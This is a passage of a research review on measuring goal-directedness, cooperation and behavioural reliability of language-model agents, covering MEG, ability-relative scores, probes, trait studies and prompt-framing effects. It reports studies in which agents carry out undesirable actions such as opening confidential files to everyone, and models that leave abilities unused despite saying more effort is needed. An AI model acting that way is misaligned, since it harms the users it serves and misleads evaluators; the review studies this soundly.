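Orseau and his co-authors tested this formula on a triangle that the experimenter steered around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were the four balloons, and the candidate reflexes depended only on the square ahead and the previous move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, they overwhelmingly favoured a device. A wandering route of 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away gave odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent, higher than for the direct route to an easier balloon.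 The formula therefore measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, which can be high even when the system pursues the goal inefficiently.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use random choice as the alternative. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over random guessing when an observer predicts a system's choices from a stated goal. They write the goal as a utility $U$ for each outcome. They then model agents that pursue it with different degrees of competence, which a number $\beta$ represents. For a choice $d$ in situation $s$,

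$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s])}$$

At $\beta = 0$ this agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score is

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \log\frac{1}{n}$$

where the average runs over the system's actual choices.

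In one example, a mouse can go left or right and the cheese is on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time. Under that agent, the average log probability of the mouse's choices is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2$, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives $\ln 0.5$, or about −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

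A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and his co-authors note that a minus sign could mark such cases. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, and a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions, so raw scores from a two-option game and a longer task are not directly comparable.

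The experimenters tested the measure in a small grid where the best route runs beside a cliff and wind sometimes pushes the agent upwards. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to four. The score for reaching the goal area fell, even though the agent still played optimally, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying. When the program could search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one the experimenters had set.

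A language model's score depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. If the candidate goals can refer to the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score. A model that always answers "J" would count as perfectly directed at answering "J". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using outcomes outside the system, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. But if the researcher leaves out the outcome the system actually pursues, the score will be misleadingly low.

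MEG also doesn't separate effort from skill. If one mouse has a poor sense of smell but tries hard, and another has a good sense of smell but barely tries, both might find the cheese 80% of the time, and both would score 0.19.

### What the model's abilities would allow

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring a model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

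$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average performance, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average for random choices, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best average that the model's measured abilities would allow. A model that fully uses its abilities scores 1, and one that performs at chance scores 0.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 8, 9 and 10 cm high. It can learn the heights only by taking noisy measurements. The possible towers are 17, 18 and 19 cm high, so random choices average 18 cm. In a separate test the model measures single blocks carefully, and a simulation shows that towers built with this accuracy would average 18.8 cm. In the real task its towers average only 18.4 cm. Its score is (18.4 − 18) / (18.8 − 18), or 0.5, because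 it gained only half of the advantage over random choices that its abilities allowed. A second model measures less accurately, so its simulated towers average only 18.4 cm. If its real towers also average 18.4 cm, it scores 1.

Scores become unstable when a model's abilities would allow it to do only slightly better than chance. If a third model's accuracy would allow towers averaging 18.1 cm and its towers happen to average 18.2 cm, it scores 2. Everitt and colleagues read any score above 1 as a sign that the estimate of ability is wrong, but here a one-millimetre difference doubles the score from 1 to 2.

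Everitt and colleagues' experiments used three to five blocks. In the first task, Information Gathering, the model had to build the tallest two-block tower. In Cognitive Effort, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers move by move. The program replaced moves with random ones 20% of the time and added a distracting passage from Wikipedia 20% of the time. The Combined task was the same except that the model had to measure the blocks first. The researchers tested the component skills separately: estimating a height, thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best and carrying out a plan. They then ran 10,000 simulations per task and setting to find what a model with the error rates from those tests could achieve.

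The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies, so the scores are for an older kind of model.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfalls on the two tasks that required measuring were small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and conversation length did not explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and said that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o carried out plans almost perfectly when that was the whole task but did no better than other models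 at Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence of a single underlying tendency. Two other tests gave similar rankings. One recorded whether a model rebuilt a tower that had fallen, and the other counted how many measurements a model took before estimating a single block's height. However, the Gemini models, which were three of the eight, broke the pattern in the rebuilding test. All the tests also used the same block environment, so some of the agreement may come from the shared method.

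The score is accurate only if the model tries hard in the component tests. If it takes too few measurements in those tests as well, $R_{\text{able}}$ comes out too low and its goal-directedness too high. The model must also understand how the component skills fit together, or poor planning will be mistaken for lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always seem to have understood this, although in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

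A model might also score low because it has another goal. For example, if a company has trained it to keep its answers short, measuring repeatedly conflicts with that training. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when prompted to "really go for it" and shorter ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell short of what its abilities allowed.

### Looking inside the model

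A model can also fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. If it heads for the wrong corner of a grid, its moves may still be sensible given its internal estimate of its own position. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors by examining the model's internal activations as well as its moves. They studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

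The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and it also fell as the researchers added walls. They then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. A model that relied on a habit such as "usually go right" should have done worse on some of the altered grids.

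Adding a key affected the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys help players progress, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

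To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's internal activations. The better probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was much less accurate about walls. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of this decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while accuracy in decoding the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Before reasoning, a probe predicted the first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since a path across a grid often continues in the same direction.

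On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that in many failures the model was still pursuing its goal but had an inaccurate picture of the grid. This is plausible, but the 57.9% needs to be compared with a chance baseline. On a mostly open grid, about two of the four possible moves bring the model closer to the goal, so many wrong moves would be optimal even on a map that placed the model and goal at random. The decoded map also explained the model's moves less well overall, since 82.5% of them were optimal on the map, compared with about 87% on the real grid.

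Arghal and colleagues attribute this shortfall to reducing a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But with more candidates, any given move is also more likely to count as optimal.

The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by replacing its activations with those from a grid in which the model or the goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer, and only in the part of the text showing the grid or just before the answer. The experiments therefore show that the activations contain a rough map, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

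### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal activations can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. Their main argument is that the same behaviour fits goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, if a model cooperates in every round, its moves can't show which goal it is pursuing.

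They also argue that MacDermott and colleagues' method is limited in games, because it models one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond strategically. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. Methods for handling this exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Researchers also have to assume a particular kind of strategic reasoning before they can measure whether the mice have goals.

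Some of their other arguments are weaker. They argue that the definition makes every behaviour goal-directed for a mouse in a grid with no cheese, because wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. But they acknowledge that MEG is zero in that case, which is a sensible result. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that probes couldn't identify from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This supports their point that different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms. It is less of a problem for Arghal and colleagues, who read the activations of a single model.

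The idea that agency depends on the observer is older than this dispute. Orseau and colleagues called their own definition relative because the result depends on which explanations an observer considers and how likely the observer thinks each one is beforehand. In one of their examples, a triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. These moves are overwhelming evidence for an agent if the observer allows for changes of goal, but equally clear evidence for a device if the observer does not.

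Abel and colleagues extend the point to four choices that any measurement of agency requires: where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The first choice matters in practice for a language model because the system might be defined as the model alone or might include its instructions, memory and tools. The larger system might pursue goals that the model alone would not.

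The best reply is that agency scores are relative but not arbitrary. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet observers who agree on the frame can measure it and check one another's results. An observer can likewise state the goal and the boundary in advance, then test whether the goal predicts behaviour in new situations. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible basis for choosing between frames. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious one may fit only the original setting. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to distinguish the goals it stores and maintains from those that are only apparent. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use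 the measures only in suitable settings.

This reply works well for Everitt and colleagues because they state the goal in the prompt and don't have to infer it. It doesn't justify a single agency score for a model in every setting. Their 0-to-1 scale measures pursuit of an assigned goal, relative to a particular list of abilities. It doesn't cover unassigned goals, which worry many safety researchers most.

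### Reading agency and cooperation together

A researcher who wants to predict how a model will behave on a shared software project might combine its goal-directedness score from tasks like the block towers with its cooperation rate from games with a known mixture of opponents. Each combination of high and low scores supports a different expectation. These expectations follow from the definitions, and no experiment has yet tested them together.

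If both scores are high, she can expect the model to work thoroughly on its own part and to help its partners when the project rewards helping as the games did. She can't infer that it will question a bad instruction. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that a careful agent would stop to question. One task was to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. On average, the models set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. These results show that diligently pursuing a user's goal can harm the user, but not how common the behaviour is in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced it.

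High agency with low cooperation suggests a model that pursues its assigned goal persistently and takes advantage of its partners when that helps. The same model may cooperate well if the project manager makes the whole team's success its goal, because helping others would then be a way to achieve it. The researcher could check this by telling the model to maximise the players' total points and seeing whether its cooperation rate rises.

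A model with low agency and high cooperation is likely to be willing but unreliable. It might readily share its test results after running only one of the five tests the work needed. Its cooperation rate is even less reassuring if it cooperates because it is weak at strategy.

A model that scores low on both measures will probably give little help and show little persistence, but it may still do harm. A low goal-directedness score means that a model leaves some of its abilities unused, and a capable model can do damage through carelessness. A researcher can also mistake lack of skill for lack of agency. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, Llama 3.2 11B set out to take the undesirable action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in only 17.7%, the lowest rate of any model, so it looked safe mainly because it often failed.

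Agency and cooperation scores need to come from separate tasks. If the prompt sets a goal of maximising the model's own points in a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, a goal-directed model should defect in the last round, so higher agency will produce lower cooperation. If the goal is the highest joint total, higher agency will produce higher cooperation. If the prompt sets no goal, there is no standard for scoring goal-directedness.

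No published framework appears to plot language models by goal-directedness and cooperation, so no such chart has been validated. Psychologists use a similar-looking chart, the interpersonal circumplex, whose axes are agency (assertiveness) and communion (warmth towards others). *Seamless Interaction* (2025) uses it to label conversations, describing high agency with low communion as arrogant or aggressive, and low agency with high communion as modest or accommodating. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a system that scores messages on the same axes. Agency in this sense differs from goal-directedness. For example, a model that quietly measures a block twenty times would score low on assertiveness and high on goal-directedness.

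*MTI* (2026) introduces the Model Temperament Index, the nearest profile based on behaviour. The index has four axes: sensitivity to the environment, compliance with instructions, the resources a model devotes to relationships, and resistance to stress. It also tests capability separately from disposition. In a sample of ten small models, the axes were largely independent among the instruction-tuned ones. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, but with ten models a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily have missed moderate correlations. Compliance and attention to relationships are also different constructs from goal-directedness and cooperation.

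The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes measuring the capabilities and propensities that make up cooperation, instead of scoring cooperation directly. It also proposes testing how each one affects outcomes when agents interact. To validate a chart of agency and cooperation, researchers would similarly need to show that models in its four corners behave differently in groups, even after accounting for general ability.

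## Whether repeated measurements agree

A chart of agency and cooperation is useful only if a model has roughly the same position on it when researchers measure the model again. Researchers can easily overstate this agreement, because there are several ways to repeat a measurement, and each holds different things constant.

### Why two runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose a model's internal score for "cooperate" is one unit higher than its score for "defect". It then cooperates 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and always at 0. Temperature changes the cooperation rate as well as the scatter around it, so two laboratories using different settings can get different rates from the same model.

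Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but agreement between runs is evidence only about the prompt used. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports fifty-round games that models played against copies of themselves, with each game repeated ten or fifteen times. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the three larger models settled into cooperation with no variation across repetitions. This shows that the prompt dependably produces cooperation, but a slightly different one might not.

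The payoffs and opponents in a test are a sample of those the researcher might have chosen, and repeating the same ones doesn't make the sample larger. A fixed order of options can make a score look more reliable than it is, because any bias towards the first option recurs in every run. Shuffling the order turns the bias into random variation that averages out.

Agent tasks have more sources of variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list tool errors, slow web services, time limits and scoring programs that accept approximate matches. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshifts from images, and ran each configuration of the agent five times. In 42% of cases, the agent finished the task in some runs and ran out of time in others.

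Mustahsan and colleagues show how a researcher with a limited budget should divide it. If she tests a model on $n$ items and runs each one $T$ times, the variance of the average score is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{nT}$$

where the first variance is between items and the second is between runs of the same item. Suppose she can afford 400 runs and items vary five times as much as runs. Testing 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten items forty times each. For a cooperation rate, it is usually better to add payoff tables and opponents than to repeat the standard game.

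### How much of the variation lies between models

A profile is supposed to tell models apart, so researchers need to know how much of the variation in scores lies between models and how much lies between runs of the same model. The intraclass correlation is the first part as a share of the total:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

This share is also the reliability of a single run. Averaging $n$ runs leaves the variance between models alone and divides the variance within models by $n$, which leads to the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

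$$R_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If only 10% of the variance in scores is between models, the score from one trajectory (the full record of what an agent did in one run) gives little information about the model that produced it. The average score from 30 trajectories has a reliability of 30 × 0.10 / (1 + 29 × 0.10), or about 0.77.

Split-half reliability is another way to estimate the same quantity. The researcher randomly divides each model's runs into two halves, scores each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Because each score uses only half the data, the correlation $r$ underestimates the reliability of the full set. Putting $n = 2$ into the Spearman–Brown formula corrects it to $2r/(1+r)$. For example, a correlation of 0.54 between halves becomes a reliability of 0.70.

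Averaging improves reliability only for tasks like those in the sample, so a gain found on 30 different coding tasks cannot be assumed to hold for negotiations. Suppose the 90% of variance within models consists of 10 points from models behaving differently on particular tasks and 80 points from run-to-run noise. If each of the 30 trajectories comes from a different task, averaging reduces both parts and the reliability is 0.77. If all 30 come from one task, averaging reduces only the noise. The average then has a reliability of 0.88 as a measure of the model's behavior on that task, but only 0.44 as a measure of its general tendency.

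Reliability also depends on which models a researcher compares. In Affonso's games, the standard deviation of cooperation rates is about 17 points across the nine frontier models and 33.6 points across single trials of Claude Opus 4.6. If the other models' trials vary as much, about a fifth of the variance lies between models, and 72 trials per model give a reliability of about 0.95. But the four Claude models in that group scored within 2.5 points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test can't rank those four even though it separates the full group well.

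Wiedmann and colleagues had the same problem. On three of their tasks, about five runs were enough on average to compare configurations with a reliability of 0.8, after excluding runs with no genuine attempt at the task. On the fourth, a quiz about astronomy, they would have needed 54 runs, because nearly every configuration relied on the same weak specialist program and their results differed little.

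Mustahsan and colleagues calculate the correlation for one agent at a time, grouping results by question instead of by model. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, the value was 0.30, which means that about 70% of the variation came from rerunning the same questions. In a set of games, a high value would show that a model responds to each game consistently. It would not show that models differ from one another, because every model could have a high value even if they all played identically.

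### Traits from the records of working agents

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied these statistics to agents doing ordinary tasks. They collected records of 345,667 runs from 21 public benchmarks, covering tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and answering research questions. They dropped runs by specially tuned models, incomplete records and runs too short to analyse, which left 213,796. They then kept only models with enough runs on at least two types of task, and drew at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task type and agent software (the program that runs the model in a loop and passes it the results of its actions). The final set had 27,803 runs from 80 models. None involved several agents working together, so the set offers no direct evidence about cooperation between agents.

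The researchers described each trajectory with 318 features. For 211 of them, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled what the agent was doing at each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. These 211 features measured how often each activity occurred, when it occurred and what followed it. A word-counting program supplied the other 107 features, such as the share of words like "we" or "never".

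A model might appear to plan a lot only because its runs came from tasks that require planning. Zhao and colleagues therefore modelled each feature as a sum:

$$\text{feature} = \text{average} + \text{task} + \text{software} + \text{model} + \text{remainder}$$

They estimated all the terms together and subtracted the task and software effects. Without the model term, the estimated effect of software that ran mostly one model would have included that model's typical behavior. The adjustment removes only average effects, so if a model plans unusually often in only one piece of software, that difference remains in the data.

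Each feature then had to pass three filters:

| Filter | What it tests | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Split-half reliability of each model's average on each task | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency | Average correlation of models' scores between pairs of tasks | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discrimination | Intraclass correlation, with models as the groups | 0.10 | 79 |

The first threshold is a convention in psychology. The second comes from studies of people, in which correlations between behaviour in different situations rarely exceed 0.30. A feature that barely passes the third can still give a fairly reliable average over 30 varied runs, as the worked example showed, so that threshold is less lenient than it looks. Even for the most distinctive feature, the use of "we", the correlation was 0.49, so about half of the variation was between runs of the same model.

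Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying dimensions that would explain why some features rise and fall together. It found two among the features of action and four among the features of language. A "planful" model describes its next action at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before it acts. "Talkative" models write full sentences where others write terse notes, and "responsible" ones use words such as "we", "you" and "please". "Energetic" models use cheerful interjections as they describe checking their work, and "absolutist" ones often use words such as "not", "never" and "always".

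Some of these names are broader than the features justify. A model could score high on "responsible" by writing politely, even if it exploited every partner. Planfulness is the factor closest to agency, but stating a plan is different from carrying it out, as Gemini 1.5 Pro showed in the block-tower experiments. The six factors also correlate only weakly with the models' answers to personality questionnaires.

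To test whether the factors depended on any one type of task, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis without each of the 12 types in turn. The two action factors appeared every time, almost unchanged. The language factors were less stable. Their number ranged from three to six. The absolutist factor changed substantially without the software engineering tasks, and no factor matched it without the dialogue tasks.

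This check is weaker than it looks because one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, supplied just over half of the 27,803 trajectories. Its command-line tasks fall into six of the 12 task types, including science, security and software engineering, so leaving out one type still left much of the benchmark in the data. Some of the consistency "across tasks" may therefore be consistency within one benchmark.

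A bigger concern is whether the labels were right. A person labelled 56 steps from eight trajectories, and agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's labels was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels on which the two action factors mostly depend. The share of planning still had a split-half reliability of 0.96, because an annotator that makes the same mistakes every time produces very stable scores. Eight trajectories are too few to estimate the agreement precisely, but the factors need a larger human check before anyone treats "planful" as a description of what the models do.

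### The Model Temperament Index

The Model Temperament Index (*MTI*) measures behaviour with a fixed set of tests, about 193 runs per model. For example, it measures sensitivity by comparing a model's answers to the same question in different wordings and settings. In the compliance test, a simulated user disagrees with the model's opinion five times, more insistently each time, and the score is the share of scenarios in which the model changes its stated opinion. *MTI* summarises the results in a four-letter code, such as FGST (fluid, guided, solitary and tough) for Mistral 7B.

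There is little evidence that these scores are reliable. All the tests ran at a temperature of zero with one default set of instructions, and the paper reports no repeat measurements of any model. Repeating the tests under those conditions would reveal little anyway. The more important uncertainty is whether different questions would have produced the same scores.

The published compliance scores suggest that repeated measurements might not agree. All the scores are multiples of one tenth, which would fit about ten scenarios per model. Llama 3.1 changed its answer in half of its scenarios. If there were ten, the 95% interval around that score would run from roughly 19% to 81%, which includes scores in all three of the index's categories (independent, mixed and guided). The boundaries between categories also come from the same ten models that they classify, and moving the boundaries by 0.05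 would reclassify two or three of those models.

Two of the stress tests, one with overly complex tasks and one with contradictory information, can identify models that break down under stress but can't rank the others. Scores on the two tests correlated 0.973 across the ten models, but that figure depends on two models that did much worse than the rest on both: DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama 3.1 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Without those two, the correlation between the published scores falls to about 0.22, because the other eight all scored close to the maximum.

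### An early finding of random responses

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in a trust game between November 2023 and January 2024. The sender starts with 12 points and can pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver returns as much as they like. Each model played both roles, in a six-round game and in a nearly identical one where a die roll after each round could end play early.

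When a human sender gave ten percentage points more, the receiver returned about three points more. For the same increase, Bard returned 0.3 points more in the six-round game, but 1.5 points less in the version with the die. Claude exchanged more in the six-round game than in a single round, as people do, but this difference disappeared when the researchers added the die. Ou and colleagues concluded that the models' responses to their partners were probably random.

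Bard's play may not have been "random", because both of its results were statistically significant and they pointed in opposite directions, which pure noise would seldom produce. The small change of rules may have altered its play. The tests may also have overstated the significance of the results, because each query had the model play five games against itself, and games from one query are unlikely to be independent. Either way, Bard's behaviour in one game did not reliably predict its behaviour in a very similar one.

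More recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games, respond to their partners far more clearly. Their cooperation rates can also be repeatable. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) repeated four conditions with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, and the model's cooperation rate changed by 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. But its rate varied by 19 points when they multiplied all the payoffs by a constant and changed nothing else, so a repeatable score does not necessarily reflect a fixed trait.

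### What counts as the same model

To repeat a measurement, a researcher has to decide what must stay the same. Zhao and colleagues treat the model as the subject and try to subtract the influence of its software. *MTI* treats the model and its set-up as one agent, so a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) creates a new subject. Differences between system prompts are therefore error that the researcher must average out if the subject is the model, but real differences between subjects if it is the whole agent.

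These differences can be larger than those between models. In the trust games, telling a model to play selfishly or unselfishly changed the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as switching to another company's model. Wiedmann and colleagues found that an agent's score depended more on the information it received about its task than on the choice of model. Their main comparison covered only three sizes of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so it may understate how much models from different companies differ. With Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit affected the score more than the information did.

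The tools available to an agent can also change what looks like a habit. When Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents in increasingly strong terms to verify their answers, the share of runs that checked an answer against some reference rose only from 19% to 22%. The share roughly tripled when they added a tool that scored an answer on request. A researcher who tested these models without the tool would judge them careless, but would find them much more diligent with it.

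What to test depends on how someone will use the profile. A company that runs one fixed agent can test that agent, and should test it again whenever a part changes. A researcher who wants to describe the model itself needs to vary the system prompt and the surrounding software, because thirty runs with the same system prompt still cover only one system prompt.

Updates raise the same problem, since a company can release a new version under an old name. Cooperation rates shift between versions, and so do the traits that Zhao and colleagues measured. Their results include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart. They also list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are almost certainly the same model, which makes them an accidental test of reliability. The scores are in standard deviations from the average model:

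| Factor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5, undated | Claude Opus 4.5, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 0.97 | −0.96 | −0.69 | −0.03 |
| Deliberate | −0.45 | 0.95 | −0.17 | −0.61 |
| Talkative | 1.06 | 0.38 | 0.03 | −0.57 |
| Responsible | 4.33 | 1.67 | −0.48 | −0.16 |
| Energetic | −0.24 | 0.33 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Absolutist | −1.34 | −0.23 | 2.38 | −0.66 |

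The two entries for Opus 4.5 differ by 0.3 to 0.7 on five of the six factors. The two versions of Sonnet differ by much more than that on planfulness, deliberateness and responsibility, so those changes are probably real, although the two versions may also have faced different tasks and software. On the absolutist factor, the two entries for Opus 4.5 are three standard deviations apart, with one among the most absolutist in the study and the other below average.

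## What happens when the wording, story or payoffs change

Rerunning the same prompt tests only that prompt. A harder test is to make a payoff-preserving change, which rewrites the prompt without changing any player's options or rewards. If a cooperation rate measures how a model responds to incentives, it should stay the same after any such change.

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, state the condition precisely. Let $u_i(a_1, a_2)$ be player $i$'s payoff when the two players choose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ give each action its new name. The new version is the same game if

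$$u_i'(\ell_1(a_1), \ell_2(a_2)) = u_i(a_1, a_2)$$

for both players and every pair of actions. "Cooperate" can become "share the client list", for example, provided that sharing the list earns what cooperating earned.

They also propose a robustness score, which is 1 if a model's choices have the same frequencies in both versions and 0 if the model always cooperates in one and never in the other. The score is lenient, since a model whose cooperation rate rises from 8.7% to 32.3% still gets about 0.94. A perfect score doesn't show competence, because a model that ignores the payoffs will also behave the same way in every version.

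A valid cooperation rate should therefore also change when the incentives do, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, three models contributed more as the multiplier on the common pot rose from 1.1 to 2.9. Researchers have tried four kinds of payoff-preserving changes: surface wording, the order of the options, the social story, and the size or display of the payoffs.

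### Surface wording and format

Some rewording makes almost no difference. When Kumar and colleagues replaced "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), their measure of how close play came to the Pareto optimum changed by 0.007.

A change of format can matter far more. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a persona (a description of the player they were to be) in a plain, descriptive or tabular format, all meant to describe the same player. In 30 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas per condition, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash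 and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Part of GPT-5.2's drop came from the interaction between the two copies. The same change of format shifted its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed rules, such as tit for tat, compared with 75.2 points against a copy of itself. When a model plays a copy of itself, both players get the new format and each can respond to the other's defections. Playing a copy also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek. A profile built from games between copies can therefore be more sensitive to wording than one built from games against fixed rules.

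The format of the game's history mattered less. Ye and colleagues presented the earlier rounds as a table or as a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The models' largest differences between formats ranged from 1.0 to 13.8 points, and only GPT-5.2's difference, 6.2 points, was statistically significant.

Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested how models respond to a default, meaning a number already filled in for them. Seven models each made a single choice in two four-player games. Players took up to 30 tokens from a shared resource in one game, and in the other they contributed up to 30 tokens to a project that succeeded only if the total reached 60. The researchers measured how much a model's probability of choosing a number increased when that number was the default, compared with when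 there was no default.

The models gave defaults extra probability in both games, but how much depended on the sentence that introduced the default. One sentence told the model to "select whatever number you prefer", and another began with "The system suggests". All four sentences left the model free to choose, yet the same model could follow the default closely with one and ignore it with another. The most permissive wording weakened the effect in both games. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that a tendency to follow defaults depends on the combination of model and prompt, not on the model alone. They switched off extended reasoning in the GPT models to read the probabilities directly, and a model that reasons before answering may be less influenced by defaults.

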